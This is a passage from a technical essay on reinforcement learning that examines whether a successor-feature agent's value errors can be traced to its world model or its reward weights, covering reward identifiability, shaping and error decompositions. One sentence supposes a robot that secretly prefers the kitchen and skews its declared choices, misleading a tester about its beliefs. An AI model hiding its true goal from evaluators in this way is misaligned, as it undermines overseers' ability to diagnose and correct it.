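where Φ and b are the same for all policies and the vector y stands for the policy. In the two rooms, y can be a single number, the probability of picking X in A. The row for left is then (0, 1, 0) + y(1, −1, 0), and the row for right is (0, 0, 1) whatever y is. When B leads to X, the agent's b is wrong. When X rises to 10, b and Φ are both right and only y is out of date. This puts the world, the policy and the reward in three separate places, which is what a tester would want. The agent pays for it by having to search for the best y whenever the reward changes. With learned predictions the search is also approximate, since it relies on a limited set of recorded transitions and only a soft penalty discourages impossible,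 negative numbers of visits.

### Putting the weights inside ψ

Other repairs avoid the search by tying each policy to the reward it suits. *Universal successor features* take the weights as an input, so that ψ(s, a, w) describes the future under the best policy for w. During training, the agent draws many different weights, and for each draw it reduces the size of

φ + γψ(s′, π_w(s′), w) − ψ(s, a, w)

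where π_w picks the action with the highest ψ · w. When a task arrives, the agent fits w as usual, then uses it twice, as an input to ψ and as the multiplier.

For the left door, ψ is (0, 1, 0) when w is (0, 3, 5), and (1, 0, 0) when w is (10, 3, 5). An agent that has trained on enough different weights therefore values left at 10 as soon as it learns the new reward, so it passes policy revaluation.

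For diagnosis, this creates a new problem, because the objective is now inside the part that was supposed to hold the dynamics. Suppose the agent misjudges X and learns the weights (2, 3, 5) when the true ones are (10, 3, 5). It knows where every door leads. A tester who can swap in the true weights at either place gets these values for left:

| Weights given to ψ as input | Weights used as multiplier | Value of left |
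|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | 3 |
| Learned | True | 3 |
| True | Learned | 2 |
| True | True | 10 |

Correcting only the multiplier changes nothing, and correcting only the input makes the value worse. Updating the multiplier worked in Kulkarni and colleagues' maze. A tester who tried it here would find the value of left still 7 too low and might blame the agent's knowledge of the world, when its only mistake was about a reward.

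Carvalho and colleagues describe a more general form in which ψ takes a separate description of the policy, z, and the agent can search over z for the policy that does best under w. A tester could then hold z fixed while changing w, but the researchers add that setting z equal to w is common in practice.

*Forward-backward representations* also tie the policy to the reward, but they do without a separately chosen feature map. They write the predicted visits to a later state s⁺, relative to how common that state is in the data, as the product of two learned vectors:

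m(s, a, s⁺) = F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺)

To prepare for a task, the agent multiplies B(s) by the reward r(s) for each state in its data and averages the results to get z. The agent then takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. If the product of F and B matches the true visits exactly, F · z is the best achievable value for any bounded reward.

The vector z both describes the reward and selects the policy, so a mistake about the reward again changes both factors of the value. The agent also uses B to predict visits and to turn rewards into z, so an error in B affects both. Di Ventura and colleagues call the training of universal successor features and of this form of forward-backward representations "pseudo reward-free", because the agent never sees the final task's reward but needs made-up tasks to learn from.

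### Features that suit every policy

Lehnert and Littman propose fixing this by changing the feature map. They call a feature map *value-predictive* if it keeps enough information about each state to compute values under one policy, and *reward-predictive* if it keeps enough to predict the expected reward after any sequence of actions. In the two rooms, a reward-predictive map must support predictions of 0 for going left and picking X, 3 for going left and picking Y, and 5 for going right and taking the exit. These predictions don't depend on what the agent usually does.

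To find such a map, they look for features from which a linear function can predict both the next reward and the successor features. They prove that if the features are a simple label for each group of states and pass this test for one policy, they pass it for every policy that treats the states in a group alike. For more general features they prove a bound. The features can express the value of any such policy to within

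(ε_r + γ ε_p ‖v‖) / (1 − γ)

where ε_r is the largest error in predicting a single reward, ε_p is the largest error in predicting the next features, and ‖v‖ is the length of the weight vector that turns features into that policy's values. The bound has one term for errors about rewards and another for errors about transitions, and it needs no particular policy.

In one experiment, the researchers compressed a 100-square maze and reused the compressed version in a second maze with different rewards and barriers. With reward-predictive features, the agent often found a near-optimal path of at most 22 steps and needed less data than a model-based learner without compression. With value-predictive features, it almost always failed, and every failed run was still going after 5,000 steps.

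In another experiment, the agent had to open a lock with three dials of five positions each. In training, the right-hand dial was broken and spun at random, so a reward-predictive map could leave it out and reduce 125 states to 25. The map still worked well when the researchers changed the winning combination and reversed the left-hand dial. But when they made the middle dial the broken one, so that the right-hand dial mattered, the agent did worse than one with no compression.

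A reward-predictive map no longer depends on a policy, but it still depends on which differences affected reward during training. If X and Y had both given a reward of 3 in training, every sequence of actions would have produced the same rewards from either place, and the map could have merged them. An agent with that map could not represent the reward at X rising to 10 while the reward at Y stayed at 3.

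### Holding the policy fixed

Stating the policy answers the objection. If the tester specifies that the agent picks Y in A, left is worth exactly 3 even after X rises to 10, so the outdated habit no longer counts as a value error. The outdated door still counts as one, because when B leads to X, no policy can reach Z through B, and the agent's value for right is 5 too high under every policy.

In a small enough problem, a tester can even recover the dynamics. Let M_a be the table of expected visits for an agent that takes action a first and then follows the policy. Lehnert and Littman show that

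P_a = (M_a − I) M⁻¹ / γ

where P_a holds the chance of every move under action a. A related identity divides an error in M between dynamics and policy.

The two rooms can be checked by eye. Right leads to B, so the row for right has to match a row for B. After the exit moves, right still has (0, 0, 1), but no action in B gives that row now. After X rises, left has (0, 1, 0), which still matches the row for picking Y in A. The tester can conclude that the row for right reflects an outdated exit, while the row for left reflects an outdated habit.

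This works because the features identify the places the agent can reach. With fewer or blended features, different dynamics can produce the same ψ. Lehnert and Littman give an example in which one state always leads to C, while another leads to D or E with equal probability. If the features of C are the average of those of D and E, the predictions from the two states match, so the tester can't recover the transitions from those predictions.

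Stating the policy is enough when the agent only has to evaluate that policy. An agent that chooses its own actions needs to know what going left is worth given what it would now do in A, which depends on its current weights. After X rises to 10, the agent still values going left at 3, which is correct for the old policy, so it goes right and collects 5 instead of 10.

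## The case that values do not determine the split

For a given set of features, the policy determines what ψ should predict. A sceptic can object that neither the agent nor the person studying it has to use those features. If many pairs of ψ and w produce the same values, a tester who attributes an error to ψ or to w may only be describing how someone chose to split the value between them.

### Choosing different features

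Barreto and colleagues call the equation r = φ · w "not restrictive", because the reward itself can be a feature. If the reward is the only feature and its weight is 1, the vacuum cleaner's features are −1 for the hall and 2 for the kitchen, and its successor features, 2.5 and 6.25, are the values. The weight is 1 for every task and can't be wrong, so any value error must be in ψ.

The robot that gave noise a weight of −1 instead of −2 had its error in w when the features were dirt and noise. If its learned reward is the only feature, the same robot has φ(hall) = 0, ψ(hall) = 5 and w = 1. A tester who compares ψ(hall) with the correct 2.5 would conclude that the error was in ψ, although the robot correctly predicts how often it will be in each room.

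This refutes the reading of "error in ψ" as "error about the world" without looking at φ. It weakens the two earlier tests much less. The single-step test still finds a faulty reward, because a step in the hall earns −1 and the robot predicts 0. The Bellman test still finds nothing wrong with the prediction, since 0 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 7.5) = 5.

A subtler version of the argument keeps several features but mixes or rescales them. For any invertible matrix A,

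ψ · w = (Aψ) · (A⁻ᵀw)

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. Multiplying the features by A multiplies ψ by A as well, because ψ is a sum of features, and the new weights undo the change.

If the robot with the wrong weight starts to measure noise in units twice as large, its ψ in the hall goes from (7.5, 2.5) to (7.5, 1.25), and its w goes from (1, −1) to (1, −2). The other robot, with the right weight and the wrong prediction, has the same numbers, so ψ and w in the hall aren't enough to tell the two apart. The feature map distinguishes them, because the rescaled robot records 0.5 units of noise for a step in the hall and predicts a reward of 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, while the other robot predicts −1.

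The predicted reward φ · w is the same in any units. A tester should compare it with the real reward, and should not compare w with a list of weights that the designers had in mind. (The choice of units can still change how much of an error each part appears to contribute.)

Forward-backward representations have this freedom too, since F and B can change in ways that cancel out in their product. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) uses this freedom in a proof that assumes B is orthonormal, which means that over the data each component has an average square of 1 and any two different components have an average product of 0. Any other B can be brought into this form, possibly with fewer components. An extra training loss pushes B towards the same form in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) and in a newer one-step method from *Can We Really Learn One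 Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026). *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies the loss on practical grounds, because it keeps B from collapsing and makes the learned space better conditioned.

The loss does not determine B and F uniquely. Rotating them together keeps B orthonormal and leaves every product unchanged, and the task vector z rotates with them. A tester therefore has no reason to interpret the third component of z, for example, as the agent's interest in dirt.

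### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Engineers sometimes add extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns, which they call shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions leave the best policy unchanged. One assigns any number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. Whatever the agent gains by reaching a state with a high potential, it pays back on the next step, so the total depends only on where it started. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, Ng and colleagues show that any other change can spoil the best policy unless one knows more about the environment.

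If the hall has a potential of 0 and the kitchen has a potential of 5, moving from the hall to the kitchen adds 4 to the reward, each further step in the kitchen subtracts 1, and leaving it subtracts 5. In the kitchen, the value of staying falls from 7 to 2, and the value of trying to cross falls from 5.5 to 0.5. The gap is still 1.5, so a robot that picks the better action does what it did before.

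Shaping does change the values, however. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, derives the general rule that the optimal action values fall by exactly Φ(s). Someone who reads the values would therefore see the kitchen's drop by 5, even though shaping hides the objective from someone who only watches behaviour. Features that describe only which room the robot is in narrow the possibilities further, because they can express a shaping reward only when both rooms have the same potential. Such a reward adds the same amount to every step.

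Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with its value estimates raised by Φ. The two make the same updates throughout learning and, for a broad class of policies, behave indistinguishably. For example, if one robot gets a bonus for reaching the kitchen and another starts with too high an estimate of the kitchen's value, an observer could not tell from their movements which one has the altered reward.

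### What behaviour reveals about an objective

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows the environment and a person's entire policy, and wants to know the person's reward function. They describe the person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns rewards into a policy and includes the person's biases. Any reward function then fits any policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

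A robot that heads for the kitchen and stays there could be any of these:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finds the best policy | Likes dirt, dislikes noise |
| Finds the worst policy | Dislikes dirt, likes noise |
| Produces this policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else |

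Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. By that measure, the last three rows are about as simple as any explanation can be, and reversing both the planner and the reward makes the program barely longer. They also argue, less formally, that a sensible account of a human being would be more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to specify every bias. Watching the person in more environments does not necessarily help, since the observer needs assumptions about what counts as reasonable, and observation alone can't supply them.

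The result matters here because a planner can also include false beliefs. A person who walks into a locked door may want to hit the door or may think it is open. A successor-feature agent is a much easier case than a person, because its planner is a line of code that picks the action with the highest ψ · w, and a tester can inspect its weights. Reversing the signs of both ψ and w would leave every value unchanged, but a tester who knows that ψ counts visits can reject that version, because the number of visits to a room cannot be −2.5.

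*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines how much about the reward remains undetermined when the planner and the dynamics are both known. If the observer has the action values, the reward for an action can still be higher for one next state and lower for another, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. If the observer sees only a policy that picks better actions more often, the reward can also differ by potential shaping. A policy that always picks a best action leaves even more undetermined.

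Shifting rewards between landing places does no harm while the dynamics stay the same, but it can make the values wrong when the dynamics change. Suppose the robot has learned a reward of −3 for being stopped by the metal strip and +1 for getting through, when the true reward for a step in the hall is −1 either way. It gets through half the time, so the average is −1 and all its values are right. If someone then removes the strip, every crossing succeeds and the robot counts +1 for each step in the hall. Even if it learns the new dynamics perfectly, it values the hall at about 7.9 when the correct value is 3.6.

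The world changed and the robot has learned the change, so the error is entirely in the reward. No test of the robot's values before the change could have found this error. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward learned from values can be wrong by any amount wherever the transitions differ between training and deployment. Their proof requires rewards that depend on the next state, so the problem can arise with features that describe moves, such as arriving at a goal, but not with features that describe only the current room.

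### Why a table of visits is harder to rewrite

The arguments from φ = r and from the matrix A assume that the numbers in ψ can be rescaled freely. In a true successor representation, the numbers are discounted visit counts, so every row of M must add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 5 for the vacuum cleaner.

Suppose a sceptic multiplies each column of M by some number and divides that state's reward by the same number. The values stay the same. For the rows still to add up to 5, the two multipliers, d₁ for the hall and d₂ for the kitchen, must satisfy

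2.5d₁ + 2.5d₂ = 5 and 1.25d₁ + 3.75d₂ = 5

The only solution is d₁ = d₂ = 1. The same holds for any number of states. If d is the column of multipliers, every entry of Md must equal 1/(1 − γ). A column of ones satisfies this condition, and it is the only solution because M is invertible.

This rules out rescaling, but the sceptic has a better move. In matrix form the Bellman equation is V = r + γPV, so one can pick any transition matrix P and then set

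r = V − γPV

to get the values one started with. Let a robot wrongly believe that the metal strip is gone. If it also believes that a step in the hall costs 2.5 and a step in the kitchen earns 2.75, its values are 2.5 and 6.25, exactly as they should be. Its table of visits is a proper one, with rows that add up to 5. It is wrong about the doorway and about both rewards, and its two state values show none of this.

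Action values help somewhat, because this robot would value staying in the hall at −0.5, when the correct value is 1. But if its rewards can depend on the action as well as the room, some choice of rewards would hide that error too.

### Using several rewards

The way out is to ask for values under more than one reward. Suppose a tester can name as many independent rewards as there are states, and the agent reports its values for each one under the same policy. Put the rewards side by side as the columns of a matrix R and the values as the columns of V. Then V = MR, so

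M = VR⁻¹ and P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ

Two reward functions are enough for the vacuum cleaner. With the usual rewards of −1 and 2, the values are 2.5 and 6.25. When the family is away, the rewards are 1 and 2, and the values are 7.5 and 8.75. The formula recovers the table of visits, with rows (2.5, 2.5) and (1.25, 3.75), and the table gives the chances of each move, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.75). The robot that models the strip as gone would give different values under the second reward function, and the tester would recover its mistaken P.

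The result is an average over the policy. A 0.25 chance of leaving the kitchen could mean that the robot tries half the time and succeeds in half of those attempts, or that it tries a quarter of the time and always succeeds. To tell these apart, the tester has to know the policy or have values for each action.

The policy also has to stay the same. If the robot responds to the family's absence by staying in the kitchen for good, its values under the second reward become 8.33 and 10. Putting those into the formula gives rows that add up to about 5.6 and 5.9. No table of visits can have those row sums, so the tester knows something is wrong. The tester can't tell from this alone that the policy changed, because a robot that evaluates a different reward from the one the tester named can also produce impossible rows.

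*World Value Functions* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2022) describes a related method that allows the policy to change. The agent learns the value of every action for every goal it might pursue. Each goal gives one Bellman equation, and with as many goals as states there are enough equations to solve for where each action leads. The calculation requires knowing the rewards. In a grid of four rooms, the method got some moves wrong because the agent's values were not close to optimal for every state and goal. The errors went away when the researchers restricted the calculation to squares near the agent.

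That failure matters for diagnosis because a tester who recovers a wrong transition from imperfect values can't be sure whether the agent learned that transition or its values are just inaccurate.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a tester can sometimes recover the dynamics without using any values, provided the agent accepts instructions and follows them reasonably well.

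The method gives the agent either-or goals. For example, the tester might give the vacuum cleaner 50 attempts to cross from the hall, with the goal that either at most k succeed or more than k succeed, and require its first action to declare which it will aim for. A capable robot picks whichever is more likely. It declares "at most" when k is 40 and "more" when k is 10. If it switches near k = 25, the tester concludes that an attempt succeeds about half the time.

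The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed dynamics, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The agent's choices must not be random. For every goal made of up to n steps in sequence, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The estimate of a transition probability P is then off by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

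With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.07. For rare transitions, the error can be large relative to the probability itself, so an agent can be good at its tasks without having learned those transitions. An agent that is good only at immediate goals need not have learned anything about the dynamics. Richens and colleagues construct one that performs perfectly on such goals whatever the transition probabilities are.

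They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered dynamics were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act randomly or can't observe the full state, provided δ is below one half. Agents that do not act randomly need to handle only goals with two alternatives, and the error shrinks faster as goals get longer. Cifuentes notes that when the agent can't observe the state, the best way to pursue these goals is to move at random after the first choice, and the agent may succeed without detecting that it has. The result might fail if the agent loses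 something by taking longer, as agents that discount later rewards, including successor-feature agents, usually do.

The theorem is strong evidence against the idea that an agent's knowledge of the world is always a matter of interpretation. If the agent is capable and its goals are known, there is a definite answer to what it knows. But the theorem recovers the true dynamics only because the agent succeeds, so a tester can't use it to find out what a failing agent has got wrong.

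Richens and colleagues offer a variant for this. If the tester assumes that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, including its mistakes. The method can then be used as a diagnostic, but it requires an assumption about the planner of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say observation can't justify. The tester also has to assume that the agent is pursuing the goal it was given. A robot that secretly prefers the kitchen might declare "more than k" every time, and the tester would conclude that it thinks crossing is easy.

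Richens and colleagues argue that any two of the environment, the goal and the policy determine the third. Planning finds the policy from the environment and the goal, inferring rewards from behaviour finds the goal from the policy and the environment, and their own method finds the environment from the policy and the goal. None of these finds both the goal and the environment from the policy alone. A theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage does assign both beliefs and preferences to an agent whose choices are consistent enough. But Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to fit a world model and a set of preferences even to an agent that acts purely at random, and such an agent need not have learned anything.

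They also say that their theorem proves only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous enough to cover this case, since one can regard any policy as implicitly containing a world model.

### What stays ambiguous

How much of the sceptic's case survives depends on where the features come from.

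If the designers fix φ in advance, setting φ = r and using the matrix A are both ruled out. Each entry of ψ then has a correct value under the stated policy, and so does each weight, provided the features vary separately in the data. If every room had exactly half as much noise as dirt, the weights (1, −2) and (0, 0) would both predict a reward of 0 everywhere, and more such data would not help determine which the family wanted. A coin that always lies against the same wall creates the same problem. Features that describe moves also allow rewards that are right only on average, like the −3 and +1 at the doorway.

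If the agent learns φ, the coordinates are arbitrary until training stops. Grimm and colleagues fix their agent's features before giving it a task, and they describe its table of successor features as its knowledge of how to manipulate those features. Once the features are fixed, a tester can compare that agent's weights for different tasks, but comparing them with another agent's weights would be meaningless without a translation between the two sets of features. Testing φ · w against rewards and ψ against sums of φ works in any coordinates.

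But a learned φ can be wrong. If a robot's feature map registers only half the noise, the robot will predict half the noise, and that prediction will be correct under its feature map. With a weight of −2 on noise, it will then penalize noise too little. By the definitions used here this is an error of objective, because the learned reward φ · w is wrong, although an engineer might reasonably call it a fault of perception.

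With a single value network there is no φ to inspect, and the sceptic is right. Any dynamics will fit the values, given suitable rewards. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, shows what it takes to do better. If the tester knows the reward and discount factor that the agent trained with, and every action has a single certain outcome, then

V(s′) = (Q(s, a) − r(s, a)) / γ

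gives the value of the state that follows. The tester looks for the state with that value. This works only if no two states have the same value, and if the errors in the values are small compared with the gaps between them. With γ = 0.8, the errors must be less than about a fifth of the smallest gap. In the maze with two doors, rooms A and B are worth 3 and 5, so the value of each door shows which room it leads to. If the reward at Z were 3, both rooms would be worth 3 and the doors would look the same. Adamczyk's remedy is to use values from several tasks, each of which rules out some of the candidates.

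## Do the errors add up?

Suppose the designers have fixed the features and a tester has stated the policy. The tester also knows the correct ψ and w, and the ψ and w the agent learned. The value error might then divide into one definite amount due to ψ and another due to w, or there might be several equally good ways to divide it. A small example with two exits is enough to test which is true.

### A revolving door with two exits

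An agent walks through a revolving door that lets it out at a left exit or a right exit. In training, the door let it out on the left 80 percent of the time, and the exits gave rewards of 6 and 4. The agent learned all of this correctly. Then someone serviced the door, which now stops at either exit with equal probability, and the rewards changed to 10 and 0. The agent has no choices to make and each run ends at an exit, so neither the policy nor discounting matters. Primes mark the learned quantities, which are now out of date:

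| | Left exit | Right exit |
|---|---|---|
| True occupancy, ψ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Learned occupancy, ψ′ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| True weights, w | 10 | 0 |
| Learned weights, w′ | 6 | 4 |

The true value of entering the door is 5. The learned value is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6, so the value error is 0.6.

To split this error, write ψ′ as ψ + (ψ′ − ψ) and w′ as w + (w′ − w), multiply out, and subtract the true value ψ · w:

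ψ′ · w′ − ψ · w = (ψ′ − ψ) · w + ψ · (w′ − w) + (ψ′ − ψ) · (w′ − w)

The term (ψ′ − ψ) · w is the error the agent would make if only its occupancies were wrong, which is 0.3 × 10 − 0.3 × 0 = 3. The term ψ · (w′ − w) is the error it would make if only its weights were wrong, which is 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 4 = 0. The remaining term, the *interaction*, is 0.3 × (−4) − 0.3 × 4 = −2.4. The three terms sum to 0.6.

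The errors interact because the value is the product of the occupancies and the reward weights. The agent's predictions shift 0.3 of the probability from the right exit to the left. At the true rewards, that shift would add 3 to the value, because the left exit is worth 10 more. But the agent believes the left exit is worth only 2 more, so the shift adds just 0.6. The wrong occupancies therefore cause a much smaller error in the value when the weights are also wrong.

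The weights' share of the error is zero even though both weights are off by 4. The two errors cancel only because the exits are equally likely. If the agent stood right in front of the left exit, the same weights would give a value of 6 instead of 10. Each share of the error therefore applies to one state under one policy, and a share of zero does not show that the weights are right.

### Blame depends on the order of repair

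Kulkarni and colleagues corrected the weights without changing ψ, and the value recovered. But in the revolving door example, the same correction gives a value of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and increases the error from 0.6 to 3. Correcting only the occupancies gives the true value, 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, even though both weights are still wrong.

This could easily happen in practice, since w is usually quicker to relearn than ψ. After both change, an agent's values may temporarily become less accurate than before.

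A tester who corrects both parts, one after the other, and blames each for the change in value that its correction makes will get an answer that depends on the order:

| Order of correction | Value at each stage | Blame for occupancies | Blame for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, then occupancies | 5.6, 8, 5 | 3 | −2.4 |
| Occupancies, then weights | 5.6, 5, 5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders | | 1.8 | −1.2 |

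Each row adds up to 0.6. The blame of 3 is the error that the occupancies would cause by themselves, and the blame of 0.6 is the error that correcting the occupancies would remove if the weights stayed wrong. Both are useful to know, and they would be equal if there were only one fault.

The averages in the last row are the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing out what several players achieve together. It averages each player's contribution over all the orders in which they could have joined. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, adapted it to the study of inequality, and Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend it for economic models in general. It is the only rule with four properties they list:

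- The shares add up to the total.
- The order of the parts makes no difference.
- A part that never affects the outcome gets nothing.
- The shares scale and add in the same way as the outcome itself.

In one of their worked examples, two inputs are multiplied together, and the rule assigns half of the product term to each. Splitting the revolving door's interaction of −2.4 in the same way adds −1.2 to each part, which changes 3 and 0 to 1.8 and −1.2.

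The third property is valuable for diagnosis because it guarantees that accurate weights are assigned none of the error. But Audoly and colleagues warn that negative shares can mislead, and here the occupancies are assigned 300 percent of the error and the weights −200 percent. No single repair changes the value by 1.8 or by 1.2. The Shapley value is a fair way to divide the error if people have to agree on a division, but it adds no information about the agent.

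### The same problem in wage gaps

Economists have used this algebra since the 1970s to study pay gaps between groups, such as men and women. *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* (Jann, 2008) describes the method. A group's average log wage is the product of its average characteristics, such as years of education, and coefficients for how much each characteristic adds to pay. The characteristics correspond to ψ and the coefficients to w. The "threefold" version divides the pay gap into an endowments effect, a coefficients effect and an interaction, which match the three terms above.

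One can also write the threefold version from the other group's point of view, which changes the sign of the interaction. For the revolving door, that means starting from the learned quantities and calculating what each correction would remove. The terms become 0.6 for the occupancies, −2.4 for the weights and +2.4 for the interaction.

Many wage studies use two terms, one for differences in characteristics and one for everything else, which researchers often read as discrimination. Researchers then have to decide which coefficients would apply without discrimination. The men's coefficients are the right ones if employers underpay women and pay men fairly, and the women's are if employers overpay men and pay women fairly. Ronald Oaxaca called this an "index number problem". One proposal from 1983 is to average the two sets of coefficients, which gives the same shares as the Shapley value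 when there are only two parts.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for comparing things like poverty rates between years, leaves out separate interaction terms and describes this as an advantage because the results are easier to interpret. They are easier to interpret only because the method assigns the interaction to the individual factors in advance.

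A tester has a baseline that is correct by definition, the true ψ and w, while an economist comparing two groups' pay does not. This is a good reason to measure from the true quantities and report all three terms, as 3, 0 and −2.4. The report would then show what each fault does alone and how much the two faults mask each other, without assigning the −2.4 to either one.

### Tracing the error to single steps

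An error in ψ builds up over many steps, so a tester may want to trace it back to individual transition probabilities. The tool for this is the *simulation lemma*, which compares the value of one policy in two decision processes (*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, 2023). Here, these are the real world and the agent's learned model of it.

The true and learned values each obey a Bellman equation:

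V = r + γPV and V′ = r′ + γP′V′

Subtract one from the other, then add and subtract γP′V:

V′ − V = (r′ − r) + γ(P′ − P)V + γP′(V′ − V)

The unknown difference V′ − V now appears on both sides. Moving it to the left and multiplying by M′ = (I − γP′)⁻¹ gives

V′ − V = M′(r′ − r) + γM′(P′ − P)V

Adding and subtracting γPV′ instead gives a mirror image, with the true occupancies and the learned values:

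V′ − V = M(r′ − r) + γM(P′ − P)V′

In both versions, the effect of a mistake about a reward is proportional to the discounted number of visits to the place where it applies. The effect of a mistake about a move also depends on how much the possible destinations differ in value. If both rooms were worth the same, a mistake about the doorway would not change the robot's values.

Suppose a vacuum cleaner has two faults. It predicts that every attempt to cross will succeed, as if the metal strip had been removed, and it gives noise a weight of −1 instead of −2. Its learned value for the hall is about 5.71 and the true value is 2.5, so the error is about 3.21.

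| Version | Due to rewards | Due to dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Learned occupancies M′, true values V | 2.14 | 1.07 |
| True occupancies M, learned values V′ | 2.50 | 0.71 |

Both rows are exact, with no leftover term, yet the reward and dynamics terms each differ by 0.36 between them. This is because the rows correspond to the two orders of correction. The top row corrects the rewards first, while the occupancies are still wrong, and the bottom row corrects the occupancies first. The interaction of −0.36 is part of the reward term in the top row and part of the dynamics term in the bottom row. The lack of a leftover term is therefore no evidence that the division is unique.

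Published versions of the lemma differ in this way. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has one term for rewards and one for transitions, and weights both by visits in one of the two models. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines true occupancies with learned values, but assumes the rewards are the same in both worlds. Under that assumption, the interaction is zero and the two versions agree.

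The lemma can also reveal faults that don't show up in the values. The earlier robot that believed the strip was gone had exactly the right values because its wrong rewards, −2.5 and 2.75, made up for that mistake. For the hall, both versions of the lemma give two opposite errors, but the sizes differ. The version with M′ gives −1.07 for rewards and +1.07 for dynamics, while the mirror version gives −1.88 and +1.88.

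Most researchers use the lemma to derive upper bounds by replacing each error with its largest possible size, as *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) does. This removes the signs of the errors, so a bound would include both of this robot's faults without showing that they cancel.

### Dynamics and habits in one matrix

The difference P′ − P is not purely about the world either, because the policy goes into P as well. With P_a for the dynamics of action a and π_a for the probability of picking it,

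P′ − P = Σ_a π_a(P′_a − P_a) + Σ_a (π′_a − π_a)P_a + Σ_a (π′_a − π_a)(P′_a − P_a)

The sums cover errors about the dynamics, differences in policy, and a further interaction between the two.

Suppose the robot's table of visits dates from before the family fitted the strip, when the robot tried to leave the kitchen at every step and always succeeded. The table then implies a probability of 1 for leaving the kitchen. Under the stated policy and with the strip in place, the correct probability is 0.25, so the table's value is too high by 0.75. Outdated dynamics alone would cause an error of 0.25, and so would an outdated habit alone. The remaining 0.25 appears only because both are out of date. This interaction is as large as either separate error, so nobody could say whether the total error comes mainly from outdated information about the doorway or about the robot's behavior.

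If the agent learned its predictions for the stated policy, π′ equals π, so only the sum about the dynamics is left. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* handles a change of policy in a separate "policy mismatch" lemma.

### Signed shares and sizes

The sceptic's matrix A, which mixes or rescales the features, does no harm to any of these shares. If ψ and ψ′ both become A times what they were, and both sets of weights change to compensate, then

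(Aψ′ − Aψ) · (A⁻ᵀw) = (ψ′ − ψ) · w

and the same cancellation works for the other two terms. So the objection that the coordinates are arbitrary fails against the signed shares, as long as the true and learned quantities use the same features.

Errors are more commonly compared by size, usually the length of the error vector, but the result of that comparison depends on the units. At the revolving door, the error in the occupancies is (0.3, −0.3), with a length of 0.42, and the error in the weights is (−4, 4), with a length of 5.66, so the weights look much worse. If we record departures by the right exit in hundredths, so that one departure counts as 100, the errors become (0.3, −30) and (−4, 0.04), with lengths of 30 and 4, and the occupancies look much worse. The three terms are 3, 0 and −2.4 in both cases.

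Published guarantees for successor features mostly use the lengths of vectors. Di Ventura and colleagues, for example, multiply the length of the weight vector by the length of the error in ψ. For the door, this gives 4.2 in the original units and 300 in the new ones, while the actual term stays at 3. Both are valid upper bounds, but neither measures how much the error in ψ contributes to the total. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that the distance between two tasks in their theorem similarly depends on the choice of features. A bound can be far from the real error even when the units are fixed. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) tested a bound with separate terms for dynamics and rewards and found that it was typically about 65 times too large.

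Shares for single features are less robust than shares for ψ and w as a whole. Jann shows that multiplying a characteristic by a constant changes nothing, but moving its zero point shifts part of the coefficients effect between that characteristic and the constant term. For example, if a robot's features include a constant and the temperature, switching from Celsius to kelvin changes how much error is attributed to each of their weights, but not the total for w. Visits have a natural zero, so a tester can safely change their units, but mixing features together would still change each feature's share.

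### Predictions that fit no possible world

The simulation lemma assumes that the agent's occupancies come from some transition matrix P′. A neural network that learns ψ′ directly offers no such guarantee. It may have too little capacity, or it may have updated its predictions for some states and not yet for others. Suppose a vacuum cleaner has learned this table:

| Start | Visits to hall | Visits to kitchen |
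|---|---|---|
| Hall | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Kitchen | 2 | 3 |

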